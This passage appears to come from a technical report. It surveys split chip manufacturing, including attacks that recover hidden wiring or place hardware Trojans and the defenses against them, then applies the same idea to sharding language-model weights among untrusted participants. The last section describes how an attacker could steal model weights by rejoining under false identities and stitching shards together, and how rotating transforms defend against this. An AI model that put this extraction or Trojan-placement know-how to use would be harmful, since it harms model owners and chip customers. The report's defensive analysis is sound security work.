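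Splitting fabrication also makes it harder to assign responsibility for failed chips, because the FEOL foundry hands over wafers that do not yet work. Carnegie Mellon University's patent *Testing integrated circuits during split fabrication* proposes giving some of the FEOL portions a different set of wires designed only for testing. Engineers can then sacrifice those portions to check whether the transistors work and how reliable they are, without completing the real design on them.

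### Why it has not reached volume production

The NDIA working group was skeptical when it reviewed the method in 2017. It concluded that every new pairing of an FEOL and a BEOL is effectively a new manufacturing process. Engineers have to align one factory's masks with the other's wafers and make sure the materials stick together and do not crack as they heat and cool. They then have to test the combined process and build a library of proven circuit blocks for it. For comparison, the group cited an estimate that the industry spends about $500 million a year developing such blocks for TSMC.

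The two foundries also have to share details of their processes, which are among their most sensitive secrets. They would need legal agreements and would be accepting extra risk for an unusual order, probably a small one if the customer was the military. The group saw no likelihood of near-term use with an untrusted FEOL foundry. It was more hopeful about splitting work between two accredited foundries, but because both would already be trusted, the benefit would be access to specialized technology rather than added security.

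It is much easier to split the work within one company. *Obfuscating the Interconnects* (2020) mentions a 28-nanometer demonstration that Samsung ran between its plants in Austin and South Korea. This avoids sharing secrets with a competitor, but the customer has to trust that Samsung's two plants will not share the design with each other. A change of ownership can create the same problem later. When GlobalFoundries bought IBM's factories, the Burlington plant, which was the trusted half of the IARPA runs, came under the same owner as the Singapore plant, the untrusted half. The customer's protection then depended on the barriers between GlobalFoundries and its US subsidiary.

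Perez and Pagliarini wrote in 2020 that foundries rarely cooperate with each other and that split manufacturing had no path to adoption with industry support. The Common Platform, an alliance between IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries, might have provided one, but it no longer existed. In *Security-Aware Physical Synthesis of Integrated Circuits* (2023), Perez still considered the method unsuitable for large-scale production.

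Split manufacturing was probably still confined to research and small runs in 2025 and 2026, and the few signs of wider use are weak. Tezzaron's *can you trust your chips* advertises a "split-fab" service for stacked chips, with final assembly at a trusted plant in Austin, but it doesn't show that customers have bought the service in volume. *TetrisLock* (Wang, John and colleagues, 2025) remarks in passing that chip designers commonly use split manufacturing, but supports this only with research demonstrations. Neither source identifies a product in volume production, though a classified program could be using the method without disclosing it.

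The US government also has less reason to pursue split fabrication than in 2011. If Intel can supply the military with advanced chips from domestic factories, the military will not need a foreign foundry for the FEOL. Otherwise, it will face a wider technology gap than the IARPA teams did, given how far the accredited foundries now trail TSMC.

Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to quantum computing. A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations on quantum bits, or qubits, and a compiler has to translate it for a particular machine. An outside compiler normally receives the whole circuit. An earlier scheme cut the circuit into consecutive sections and sent them to different compilers, but a compiler that obtained two adjacent sections could try every way of joining them, and with five qubits there are only 120. Wang and colleagues insert random operations and others that cancel them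 out, then cut along an uneven boundary so the two parts can have different numbers of qubits. This gives an attacker many more combinations to try. In their tests, the method added one to four operations per circuit, about 20 percent, and reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent. Those figures suggest that the circuits had at most about 20 operations, so the overhead for larger ones remains uncertain.

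### What the untrusted foundry might already know

How much a split protects depends on what the attacker starts with. Most research assumes an attacker inside the FEOL foundry who has the FEOL layout and understands the process thoroughly. This attacker can easily identify the gates and visible wires, but must infer the hidden connections to recover the full netlist. The attacker's main advantage is that design software leaves clues, for example by placing connected gates close together.

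Without a split, the foundry doesn't have to solve this puzzle. Perez demonstrated this by adding Trojans to finished layouts using a standard software feature for late design changes. He made a chip with four encryption cores that leaked secret data through variations in their power use. His attacker had every layer of the layout, including the upper wires, but no netlist and no help from the design house. A later version of the method automatically found where to connect the Trojan. The work shows how much a complete layout reveals, but leaves open whether an attacker with only the FEOL could do the same.

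Other researchers assume that the attacker also has the complete netlist and wants to insert a Trojan at a specific point. The design is no longer secret in this case, because the netlist describes the whole circuit, but the attacker still has to match the netlist to the wafer. The netlist might show that one gate controls access to a privileged mode, while the FEOL contains thousands of gates of the same type. The visible wires rule out many of them. If the designer has hidden enough wires, several candidates remain, and the attacker has to guess or alter them all.

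Under this assumption, Perez and Pagliarini see little point in splitting. They regard matching the netlist to the layout as trivial and add that an insider who leaked the netlist could just as easily have stolen the original hardware code or the complete layout, including the BEOL.

The objection is convincing when the leak comes from an insider with broad access, but weaker when the attacker can get the netlist, or something close to it, without stealing anything. Many chips contain processor cores whose designs are public. A foundry could run such a design through the usual software to produce a similar netlist, though it would not have the designer's layout. These chips have no secret circuit for the split to protect, but the split could still make a targeted Trojan harder to place.

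## How the hidden wires can be recovered, and how designers respond

The foundry that makes the FEOL can see where each wire stops at the split layer, but not which loose ends the BEOL will join. Suppose a circuit has ten such gaps, each between one gate's output and another gate's input. An attacker at the foundry could match the first output with any of ten inputs, the next with any of the remaining nine, and so on, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 possible circuits. But design software places connected gates close together, because short wires are faster and use less power. If only two inputs are near enough to each output to be plausible, at most 2^10 = 1,024 circuits remain, less than 0.1 percent of the original number.

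Researchers have built several attacks that use clues like this one. These attacks recover most of the hidden wires in some small circuits but only a few percent in large ones. Designers can remove the clues or plant false ones, but this usually makes the chip larger or slower, or makes it use more power.

### Connecting the nearest pins

Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri (2013), in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?*, published the first of these attacks, which they called a proximity attack. They considered chips that the designer had divided into blocks. The wires inside each block were in the FEOL, and the BEOL contained the wires between blocks and to the chip's external connections. The attacker therefore had to match up the pins on the edges of the blocks, and could use three rules to narrow the choice before measuring any distances:

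- An input pin must connect to an output pin of another block or to an external input of the chip.
- A wire normally enters a block only once. If a signal feeds several gates in a block, the software brings in one wire and branches it inside.
- Ordinary logic rarely feeds back into itself, so the attacker can discard any connection that would create a loop.

The rule about wires entering a block once narrows the possibilities most. Without it, any output could connect to any combination of inputs, so N missing connections would allow 2^(N²) arrangements, or about 10^30 for ten connections. The rule makes the matching one-to-one, which reduces the number to N!, or 3.6 million for the ten connections in the opening example.

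The attack then picks an unconnected pin, lists the partners that the rules allow, joins it to the closest one, updates the netlist and moves on to the next pin. In a tiny test circuit called c17, the rule about inputs and outputs reduces the candidates for one pin from ten to six. This pin is 1 unit from its true partner and 1.41 units from another external input, so the attack connects it correctly.

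Across a set of small public circuits known as ISCAS-85, the attack recovered 96 percent of the missing connections on average. It recovered all of them in c17 and 94 percent in the largest circuit, c7552, which has about 3,500 gates. Researchers call this percentage the correct connection rate (CCR). When one wire feeds several gates, they can count each gate input separately. For example, if three hidden wires lead to one, one and three inputs, an attacker who gets only the third wire right has connected three of the five inputs correctly, for a CCR of 60 percent.

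This was an easy test because few wires ran between the blocks. Designers now often flatten a chip, letting software arrange all the gates together without fixed blocks. Li, Knechtel and colleagues note in *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2020) that the original attack had limited success on flattened designs and large layouts. On a flattened version of c7552, the attack's CCR fell to 42 percent.

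### Considering all the wires together

The original attack also makes one match at a time and never reconsiders it, so an early mistake can force later ones. For example, suppose four pins lie along a line, with inputs at positions 0 and 3 and outputs at positions 2 and 5. The attack starts with the output at 2 and matches it to the input at 3, one unit away. The output at 5 must then connect to the input at 0, for a total wire length of six units. Pairing 2 with 0 and 5 with 3 would have taken only four. Software designed to save wire would more likely have chosen the shorter arrangement.

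Rajendran and a new group of co-authors addressed this with a network-flow attack, which they first presented in 2016. It treats the missing wires as a set of pipes running from outputs to inputs. Each possible pipe has a cost that rises with its length, and the attack looks for the cheapest way to supply every input. Perez and Pagliarini explain that it keeps the rule against loops and adds three clues:

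- **Load:** A gate can drive only a limited electrical load, so it cannot feed too many inputs or very long wires.
- **Direction:** A wire that stops at the split layer has usually been heading toward its destination.
- **Timing:** The attacker can estimate the chip's clock speed and discard connections that would make a signal arrive too late.

On the flattened c7552, the network-flow attack raised the CCR from 42 to 93 percent. On b18, a circuit of about 94,000 gates, it raised the CCR from less than 1 percent to only 17 percent. The attack also becomes very slow as circuits grow. Li and colleagues ran the published program with a time limit of 100,000 seconds (nearly 28 hours), and it failed to finish on five of 16 circuits when the cut came after M1 and on two when it came after M3.

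### Learning from other layouts

In 2016, Magaña, Shi and Davoodi tried a much larger circuit, superblue1, which has about 847,000 gates. They cut it after M2 and tested four ways of using gate and wire positions to find likely partners. According to Perez and Pagliarini, the best CCR was about 5.5 percent, even though the researchers assumed the attacker already had the netlist.

Two years later, Zhang, Magaña and Davoodi applied machine learning to the same circuit. They trained a classifier to recognize which loose ends were connected, using pairs from layouts whose upper wires they knew. The classifier used gate sizes and pin types as well as positions. It still found the exact match only 2.6 percent of the time with a cut after M4 and 2.1 percent with a cut after M6.

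Perez and Pagliarini point out that this method needs complete layouts to learn from, which an attacker with a single FEOL may lack. This is probably not much of an obstacle for a commercial foundry, because most of its customers send it whole designs. It may be harder to get layouts made in much the same way as the target, which Li and colleagues assume the attacker has.

Li and colleagues trained a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many layers of simple calculations. For every loose end leading to an input, the attack first selects up to 31 possible sources, mainly by distance. If the true source is not among them, the guess will be wrong. The network receives measurements of each possible pairing, such as distance, wire length and electrical load. It also receives pictures of the wiring around each loose end at three scales, which can show details that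 the measurements leave out, such as crowding.

The network then compares the candidates and picks the most likely one. Li and colleagues found that this worked better than judging each pair separately. A typical list contains 30 wrong sources and one right one, so a program that labeled every pair "not connected" would be correct for 97 percent of pairs without recovering any wires.

In tests on 16 circuits, the neural network was slightly more accurate than the network-flow attack and far faster. On the circuits that both attacks finished, its average CCR was 11 percent with a cut after M1, compared with 9 percent for network flow. With a cut after M3, the neural network averaged 66 percent and network flow 59 percent. The neural network took an average of about 11 seconds on the M1 layouts, and network flow took almost four hours. Network flow did better on several circuits.

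The neural network also finished the circuits that network flow could not. On b18, it got 4.6 percent of connections right after M1 and 23.7 percent after M3. b18 has 33,703 possible sources at M1, so choosing one at random would succeed about 0.003 percent of the time. The neural network's M1 result was roughly 1,500 times better than that. It was trained on only nine designs. A foundry with thousands of layouts might do better, although nobody has shown how much the extra examples would help.

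### Comparing the results

The table gives the main results. "Not stated" means that Perez and Pagliarini's survey gives no split layer for the test.

| Attack | Circuit | Gates | Split after | CCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity, design in blocks | ISCAS-85 average | up to 3,500 | Not stated | 96% |
| Proximity, flattened design | c7552 | 3,500 | Not stated | 42% |
| Network flow | c7552 | 3,500 | Not stated | 93% |
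| Network flow | b18 | 94,000 | Not stated | 17% |
| Deep learning | c7552 | 3,500 | M1 | 11% |
| Deep learning | c7552 | 3,500 | M3 | 72% |
| Deep learning | b18 | 94,000 | M1 | 5% |
| Deep learning | b18 | 94,000 | M3 | 24% |
| Gate positions | superblue1 | 847,000 | M2 | 5% |
| Machine learning | superblue1 | 847,000 | M4 | 3% |

Size affects how well split manufacturing hides a chip's wiring, because a larger circuit has more candidates for each connection. But the tests also differed in where the researchers cut the chip, how they laid it out and what they let the attacker know, so they don't show that split manufacturing fails for small chips and works for large ones. When Li and colleagues ran the network-flow attack on their own layouts of c7552, it scored 12 percent with a cut after M1 and 50 percent with a cut after M3. The same attack had earlier scored 93 percent on the same circuit.

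A high cut can also leave few connections to recover, even in a large circuit. In superblue1, a cut after M8 leaves 1.2 percent as many loose ends as a cut after M2. An attack could recover a high share of these connections but still find very few wires. For this reason, Perez and Pagliarini left the M8 results out of their comparison.

The test circuits are another weakness. Engineers created the ISCAS-85 set to compare methods of testing chips for manufacturing faults, and it contains no encryption circuits. Even superblue1 is small next to modern chips, which have billions of transistors. Perez and Pagliarini considered the security of split manufacturing unsettled because the results were so inconsistent, and they called for a common set of circuits and measures.

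### What a short list of candidates is worth

An attack that rarely finds the exact match can still narrow the search. On superblue1, the widest search method Magaña and colleagues tried had a CCR of only 0.65 percent, but its list of candidates included the right match 82 percent of the time. Machine learning achieved about the same with a cut after M6. But Li and colleagues report that with a cut after M4, the best classifier left several hundred or even thousands of candidates for each connection.

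Lists of this kind are not enough to copy a whole chip. Suppose a circuit has a million loose ends and the attacker narrows the candidates for each to 1,000. That halves the uncertainty about each wire, from about 20 bits to 10, but 100 wires would still allow 1,000^100 = 10^300 combinations, far too many to try. Some lists would also omit the right match. If each list has an independent 82 percent chance of including it, the chance that all 20 lists are right for a block with 20 hidden wires is only about 2 percent.

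Short lists are more useful for inserting a hardware Trojan, because the attacker may need to identify only one or two wires. An attacker with ten candidates for an important control signal could study each one or tamper with all ten, though tampering in more places makes discovery more likely. Lists are also a good starting point for someone who can test guesses on a working chip.

An attacker who recovers part of a netlist can use it to recover more. Perez and Pagliarini give the example of a design that uses the same block many times. An attacker who reconstructs one copy can look for the same pattern elsewhere, which the automated attacks do not do. Memory is especially exposed because it consists of regular arrays of identical cells. Vaidyanathan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon showed that an attacker could recognize those cells in the FEOL and then use knowledge of how memories normally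 work to infer the hidden wires. They responded by building memories with less regular supporting circuits. The CCR for a whole chip can therefore be low even when an attacker has recovered nearly all of a valuable part of it.

### Testing guesses on a working chip

An attacker who has an oracle, a working copy of the chip, can check guesses against it. Perez and Pagliarini describe an attack by Chen and Vemuri that uses an oracle and a SAT solver, a program that finds true or false values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The attack treats each hidden connection as a switch with an unknown setting. Together the settings form a key, and the right key produces the right circuit.

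Suppose two signals, A and B, disappear into the BEOL. Somewhere else the attacker sees a gate with two unconnected inputs, which outputs 1 only when its first input is 1 and its second is 0. One key bit says which signal feeds the first input, and another says which feeds the second. That gives four possible circuits:

| Key | First input | Second input | Output when A=0, B=1 | Output when A=1, B=0 |
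|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | A | A | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | A | B | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | B | A | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | B | B | 0 | 0 |

The SAT solver searches for an input that produces different outputs under the remaining keys. It might first find A=0, B=1. The attacker feeds this to the working chip and gets 0, which rules out key 10. Next the solver finds A=1, B=0, and the chip outputs 1. Only key 01 would produce that output, so the attacker has recovered both wires.

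With more wires, one query can rule out a very large number of keys at once, so the attacker doesn't need to test every combination. The solver stops when no input can distinguish between the keys that remain, and any of those keys gives a circuit that behaves correctly. If the gate in the example had been an ordinary AND gate, for instance, swapping A and B would not have changed its output, so the attacker could have used either arrangement without knowing which was the original.

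Wrong guesses about hidden wires often create loops, which can confuse the solver. Chen and Vemuri's attack first finds the possible loops and adds conditions that forbid them. It recovered a circuit with the correct logic in every test, including b18. The recovered wires were identical to the originals in seven of the circuits. In the others, the wires differed but the circuit gave the same outputs, so a copy might run at a different speed unless the attacker laid it out again.

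Chen and Vemuri later used distance to shorten the list of possible connections before starting the solver, which significantly reduced the attack time. In the opening example, choosing among ten sources takes four key bits for each input, or 40 for ten inputs. If ruling out sources by distance leaves two for each input, ten bits are enough.

The SAT attack's main limitation is that it requires a working chip. A foundry making the first batch of a new design has none, and it may never get one if the chip is for a military system or a spacecraft. If the chip is on sale, the foundry can buy it and use the recovered netlist to make its own copies. But anyone who owns the chip could also take it apart and trace the wires directly from images. The attack therefore matters most when the attacker can query a chip but cannot take it apart, or finds the imaging too difficult.

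### Removing the clues or planting false ones

The attacks depend on predictable patterns in how design software arranges a chip, so designers can defend a split chip by changing that arrangement. The table compares four responses on c7552, using CCR figures from Perez and Pagliarini's survey.

| Response | What the designer does | CCR before | CCR after | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin swapping | Exchanges the positions of pins on the edges of blocks | 94% | 91% | No overhead given |
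| Netlist randomization | Lays out a wrong circuit and corrects it in the BEOL | 94% | 0% | Under 10% |
| Concerted wire lifting | Moves selected wires above the split layer | 98% | 0% | 17% more area, 9% more power |
| Placement by color | Keeps connected gates in separate regions | 13% | 2% | About 60% more area, 50% more power and up to 18% more delay |

The overheads for placement by color are averages over ten circuits. The method's starting CCR is low because the researchers cut the chip after M1, where the attack was already weak. The table therefore can't show which method is best.

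Rajendran and colleagues proposed pin swapping as a defense together with their original attack. If a designer swaps two output pins on the edge of a block, the nearest match for each becomes the wrong one. They chose the swaps to make the attacker's reconstructed circuit as useless as possible. They measured this by Hamming distance, the share of output bits that differ between two circuits given the same input. The ideal is 50 percent rather than 100, because if every bit were wrong, the attacker could fix the circuit by inverting all its outputs.

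For c7552, 49 swaps were enough to reach 50 percent. The attacker still got 91 percent of the connections right, but the reconstructed circuit's outputs were no better than random guesses. Pin swapping may therefore stop someone from manufacturing the stolen design as is. It is much weaker against an engineer who wants to study the design or find a place for a Trojan, because most of the recovered wiring is correct.

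Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2018), in *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing*, gave the design software a false netlist. They swapped connections at random, had the software place and route the resulting wrong circuit, and then restored the right connections in the BEOL using special cells that act like small switch boxes. Gates in the FEOL are therefore close to the gates they were wrongly connected to, so an attacker who follows the usual clues reconstructs the wrong circuit.

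This method reduced the CCR to zero on both c7552 and a smaller circuit. Perez and Pagliarini list its overhead in power, performance and area as under 10 percent. That figure may be unreliable, because the same table also gives under 10 percent for placement by color, whose inventors measured overheads several times higher.

Wire lifting is a more direct response. The designer moves chosen wires up into the BEOL instead of lowering the split layer for the whole chip. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Design-for-Trust Techniques* describes a method called concerted wire lifting, which starts with wires that feed many gates, because one wrong guess about such a wire causes errors in many places. The method uses special cells to control the distance between loose ends, so that distance no longer indicates which ends match. For short wires, which are easy to identify, it adds a dummy source that looks as plausible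 as the real one.

The attack they tested made no correct connections in c7552, averaged over cuts after M3, M4 and M5, but the reconstructed circuit produced the right value for about 74 percent of output bits. Pin swapping had the reverse result, with nearly all the connections right but useless outputs. A designer worried about theft and one worried about Trojans could therefore reasonably prefer different defenses. The NYU team proposed another measure, the percentage of the whole netlist that the attacker recovers, because they thought it better showed how much of the design was at risk.

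Smaller changes to the wiring can work on larger circuits too. In one method that Perez and Pagliarini review, the designer lifts and extends wires within the rules of a common manufacturing process. This reduced the CCR on b18 from 12 to 3 percent and added less than 5 percent to the wire length. Moving gates was less effective in another study of the same circuit. One version reduced the CCR only from 15 to 14 percent, and two others made the attack slightly more successful.

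### Measuring what a layout reveals

Testing a layout against one attack says little about how it would fare against another. Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Split Manufacturing*, wanted a measure of the clue itself. They considered every pair of gates and defined two quantities. X is 1 if the gates are connected and 0 if they are not, and D is the distance between them. The information that distance gives about connection is

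*I(X;D) = H(X) − H(X|D)*

H(X) is the attacker's uncertainty, in bits, about whether a pair is connected. H(X|D) is the uncertainty that remains once the attacker knows the distance. The difference is called the mutual information.

Suppose two out of eight pairs of gates are connected. Before measuring any distances, the attacker's uncertainty is about 0.81 bits per pair. If the two connected pairs are the only ones close together, distance shows exactly which pairs are connected, so H(X|D) is zero and the mutual information is 0.81 bits. Suppose instead that four pairs are close together and four are far apart, with one connected pair in each group. One pair in four is connected in both groups, so the uncertainty remains 0.81 bits after measuring distance and the mutual information is zero.

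To test the measure, Sengupta and colleagues made 11 layouts of c7552, shuffling a larger share of the gates each time. With a cut after M1, the attacker's success fell roughly in proportion to the mutual information. Shuffling all the gates reduced the mutual information by 97 percent on average across their ten circuits. But it pulled connected gates far apart, and some overheads were as high as 600 percent.

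Other methods aimed for a similar effect with less overhead. One assigned each gate a color so that no two connected gates had the same color, then put each color in its own fenced region of the chip. Another grouped gates by type, because gates of the same type are seldom connected to each other. These methods reduced the mutual information by 87 to 90 percent. On average, they reduced the success of the network-flow attack by a factor of about five when the chip was split after M1, three after M2 and less than two after M3.

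The protection weakened further as the cut moved up. With gates grouped by type, the attacker recovered about 4 percent of the connections in c7552 after M1, but 39 percent after M3 and 71 percent after M6. By M6, even complete shuffling was worse than no protection. The lower metal layers already carried each wire most of the way to its destination, so the loose ends were close together even though the gates were not. For high cuts, Sengupta and colleagues recommended measuring the distance between loose ends instead.

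These defenses are therefore strongest at the low cuts that cost the most to manufacture.

### Making gates impossible to tell apart

*Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues, 2013) considers an attacker who already has the netlist and needs to find where to put a Trojan. It measures how well hidden wires prevent this with k-security, which a design has if every gate in the FEOL could be any of at least k gates in the netlist.

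A chain of four identical gates shows how this works. In the netlist, gate 1 feeds gate 2, which feeds gate 3, which feeds gate 4. If all three wires are visible, the attacker can identify every gate by its place in the chain, so k is 1. If the designer hides the middle wire, the attacker sees two separate pairs. The first gate in either pair could be gate 1 or gate 3, and the second could be gate 2 or gate 4, so k is 2. Hiding all three wires makes the four gates indistinguishable and raises k to 4. An attacker who wanted to alter gate 3 would have a one in two chance of finding it when k is 2, and one in four when k is 4.

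The rarest type of gate limits the k a design can reach, because an attacker can recognize gate types even when the designer hides every wire. A circuit with only three gates of a certain type can't have a k above 3 unless the designer adds more of that type.

High security requires more wire and makes the circuit slower. On c432, a circuit of 160 gates, hiding every wire raised k to 48 but increased the total wire length by 477 percent. Sengupta and colleagues put the increase in delay from this approach at about 200 percent. A later method adds dummy gates and dummy wires so that the designer can hide fewer real wires. Perez and Pagliarini report that it reached a k of 15 on c432 with 18 percent more area and 180 percent more wire. Reaching a k of 25 required 58 percent more area and nearly 300 percent more wire.

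These costs may be lower for stacked chips. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025) describes work that combined k-security with randomized layouts and reports a large gain in security at low cost. Designers of a stacked chip can send whole layers to different foundries rather than hiding only the upper wires, so the low cost may not carry over to a flat chip.

### What it means when an attack fails

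An attack that recovers few wires shows only that one set of clues, used in one way, was not enough. It doesn't put an upper limit on what an attacker could learn. On the flattened c7552, for example, the original proximity attack found 42 percent of the wires, and the network-flow attack more than doubled that without more access to the chip. Sengupta and colleagues wrote that the network-flow attack had made most earlier defenses insecure.

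A CCR of zero can be especially misleading, because it may mean either that the attacker has no useful information or that the attacker trusted clues the designer had falsified. An attacker who knew about the deception could ignore those clues or learn to recognize signs of tampering. Li and colleagues trained their neural network only on ordinary layouts and left protected ones to future work. A foundry that had a copy of the defensive software could run it on public circuits and train a new attack on the results. NYU Abu Dhabi offers protected layouts of four circuits for download so that other researchers can test them.

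Formal measures do not depend on a particular attack, but each covers only certain information. Mutual information measures how much distance reveals, but it leaves out the direction of a wire, the load on a gate and the timing of a signal, all of which the network-flow attack uses. The k-security calculation considers the types of gates and the visible wires, but not where the gates are. If 20 gates could each be the attacker's target, and one of them is right next to the gates that the target should connect to, the attacker has a strong reason to try it first. Perez and Pagliarini note that Imeson and colleagues did not test their protected circuits against a proximity attack.

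Designers can also make the hidden connections depend on a secret key that the layout does not reflect. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* does this by locking the FEOL and running the key through the BEOL, and it provides a formal definition of security and proofs. The strength of such a scheme depends mostly on the locking.

Recent papers sometimes claim more than the evidence from conventional chips supports. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) calls split manufacturing "highly effective" and argues that foundries making separate chiplets cannot infer the complete netlist because they never see the wiring between them. Attacks on conventional chips do not test this directly, since they rely on gates and loose wire ends that share one layout, but they do show that a foundry can often infer connections it has never seen. The claim needs to be tested separately against attackers who know how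 designers usually arrange the connection points on a chiplet.

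## Dividing a model's layers among many participants

A language model runs its layers in sequence, so a developer can give each block of layers to a different party. Each party then holds only a shard of the model's weights, much as an FEOL foundry lacks the upper wires. The startup Pluralis Research wants strangers to train and run large models together over the internet in this way. Its method makes shards copied at different times incompatible, but it offers much less protection against a group that holds most of the layers at once.

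### Full copies and shards

Most large training runs already use many processors, but some ways of sharing the work don't split up the weights. In data-parallel training, every node (a participating computer) holds a full copy of the model and works on its own batch of examples. The nodes average the corrections they have calculated, and each makes the same update. This method therefore keeps no part of the model secret from the participants. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes a project in which volunteers trained a small language model in 22 days on consumer hardware, with a copy of the weights on every node.

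In pipeline parallelism, each participant holds a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. The first participant runs its layers on the input text and sends the results, called activations, to the second. The last participant produces the model's prediction. During training, participants also send corrections back in reverse order. They do not exchange weights.

Storing weights in pieces is not enough to keep them secret. In fully sharded training, a common method for very large models, each processor stores a slice of every layer but collects the other slices whenever it runs that layer, so it ends up handling all the weights. In pipeline training, each participant runs only its own layers and never needs another participant's.

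Long, who works at Pluralis, wants this separation for financial reasons. Under his proposal, Protocol Learning, people who contribute computing power receive part-ownership of the model, and customers pay to use it. If one participant could take the complete weights, they could run the model more cheaply in an ordinary data center, and the other owners' shares would lose most of their value. The training recipe and data can be public, whereas the compartments in RAND's example protect the recipe. If they are public, a thief who gets only some of the weights already knows how to train the rest.

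### Collecting shards by rejoining

In a pipeline open to strangers, a participant can join, copy stage 3, leave, and come back under another name to receive stage 5. Security researchers call this use of false identities a Sybil attack. Because the weights of a finished model do not change, shards copied weeks apart still fit together. Joining separately obtained shards into one working model is called stitching.

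Split manufacturing is less exposed to this attack, because a foundry cannot easily return under a new identity. The nearest equivalent was GlobalFoundries' purchase of IBM's factories, which put both halves of IARPA's test chips under one owner.

Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, estimate the attacker's chance of collecting every stage as

*(pRT)^S*

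Here p is the share of nodes the attacker controls, and S is the number of stages. R is the number of replicas, which are copies of each stage that run at the same time in case some nodes drop out. T is the number of time steps, and the calculation assumes that the network assigns nodes to stages at random in each step. The attacker's chance of getting a particular stage is about pR in one step and about pRT over T steps, and the attacker has to succeed for all S stages.

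Suppose the attacker controls 10 of 10,000 nodes, so p is 0.001, and the model has eight stages with ten replicas each. After ten time steps, the chance is approximately (0.001 × 10 × 10)^8 = 0.1^8, or one in 100 million. This approximation stops working as pRT approaches 1, the value it reaches here at 100 steps. The fuller formula behind it gives a chance of about 3 percent after 100 steps and 95 percent after 500.

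### Making old shards incompatible

Long and colleagues' defense repeatedly changes the weights without changing the model's output. For example, a model might have two stages with one weight each. The first stage multiplies its input by 2 and the second multiplies the result by 3, so an input of 1 gives 6. The participants then choose a random number, say 5. The first multiplies its weight by 5 and the second divides its weight by 5. Their weights are now 10 and 0.6, and the output is still 6. Later they do the same with 2, which changes the weights to 20 and 0.3.

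| Time | First weight | Second weight | Output for an input of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| After one transform | 10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| After two transforms | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Copies from different times | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |

An attacker who copied the first stage after one transform and the second stage after two gets 3 instead of 6. To repair the stitched model, the attacker has to multiply by 2, the transform that came between the two copies. Participants delete each transform after using it, but someone who took part in the latest change could have kept the number. Newcomers therefore have to wait two time steps before they receive a stage. By then, at least one transform the attacker never saw separates the old copy from the new one.

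In a real model, the weights are matrices and the transform is a random invertible matrix, one that another matrix can undo. If V is the last weight matrix of one stage, U is the first of the next, and M is the transform, the participants replace V with VM and U with M⁻¹U. This leaves the product unchanged, because VMM⁻¹U = VU. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, M has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million entries, so an attacker cannot find it by guessing.

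The preferred transforms are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the activations without stretching them and so keep rounding errors small. Participants choose these matrices uniformly at random, so the choice has no pattern for an attacker to exploit, unlike the chip layouts that proximity attacks target.

The layout of a transformer, the usual design for language models, adds more protection because each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. For this addition to work after a transform, the path carrying the input forward must convert it from the form used at the incoming boundary to the form used at the outgoing one. A copied stage therefore has to match both of its neighbors. Without this path, an attacker could combine the incoming half of a stage from one time with the outgoing half from another.

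Long and colleagues calculate that an attacker on a transformer would need to capture all the stages within three consecutive time steps, which has a probability of about

*(T − 2)(3pR)^S*

There are T − 2 such three-step periods in T time steps, and 3pR is roughly the chance of getting a particular stage during one of them. In the same example, the chance after ten steps is 8 × 0.03^8, or about one in 190 billion. The exponent S no longer applies to T, so waiting twice as long only doubles the attacker's chance, whereas without transforms it would multiply the chance by up to 2^8 = 256.

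The table applies the fuller formulas to the same attacker. At one transform every 30 seconds, a million time steps take almost a year.

| Time steps | No transforms | Transforms, without the added path | Transforms in a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 17 billion |
| 500 | 95% | 0.07% | 1 in 3.4 billion |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | 91% | 1 in 340 million |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1 in 1.7 million |

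These odds depend heavily on the attacker's share of the network. Long and colleagues consider values of p up to 0.01. With 1 percent of the nodes instead of 0.1 percent, the attacker in this example could expect to capture everything within about 47,000 steps, or 16 days. Dividing the model into 20 stages would lengthen the expected time to hundreds of thousands of years. Adding replicas for reliability shortens it and so reduces secrecy somewhat, because the attacker gets more chances to capture each stage.

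The calculation may be too pessimistic in one respect. Long and colleagues recommend letting nodes keep the stage they first receive, which would make collecting the other stages much slower.

### Testing the transforms

In work published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Long and colleagues tested whether repeated transforms damage a model. They applied 10,000 transforms to Llama-3.2-1B and to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, then measured perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point in a text, so lower is better. With 32-bit numbers, it changed by less than 0.01.

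With 16-bit numbers, which use half the memory, rounding errors accumulated until the models became unusable. Long and colleagues solved this by keeping a high-precision copy of each shard on disk, transforming that copy, and loading a rounded version onto the processor.

For Llama-3.2-1B, a transform every 30 seconds made inference about 3 percent slower, used about 10 percent more processor memory, and increased network traffic by about 0.1 percent. Long and colleagues also trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, with and without orthogonal transforms. The final results were nearly identical, and training with the transforms took 1.6 percent longer.

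The transforms restrict how participants can train. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps a running average of squared corrections. Squaring removes the plus and minus signs, so a participant cannot convert this average after a transform. Long and colleagues used Muon instead, which does not need this average.

### Repairing a stitched model

An attacker with a complete set of incompatible shards could try to repair the model by training it further. Long and colleagues tested this on two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Meta's release and one they trained themselves. They treated each layer as a separate stage and combined layers from different times. The stitched models started at a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. Reducing it to 20, close to the original's 19, took at least 60 percent of the compute needed to train a new model to that level. With orthogonal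 transforms, reaching 17 took about 80 percent.

These percentages measure nearly the same thing as Martic and colleagues' difficulty score, which was about 40 percent for their image classifiers. Both give only an upper limit on what an attacker needs.

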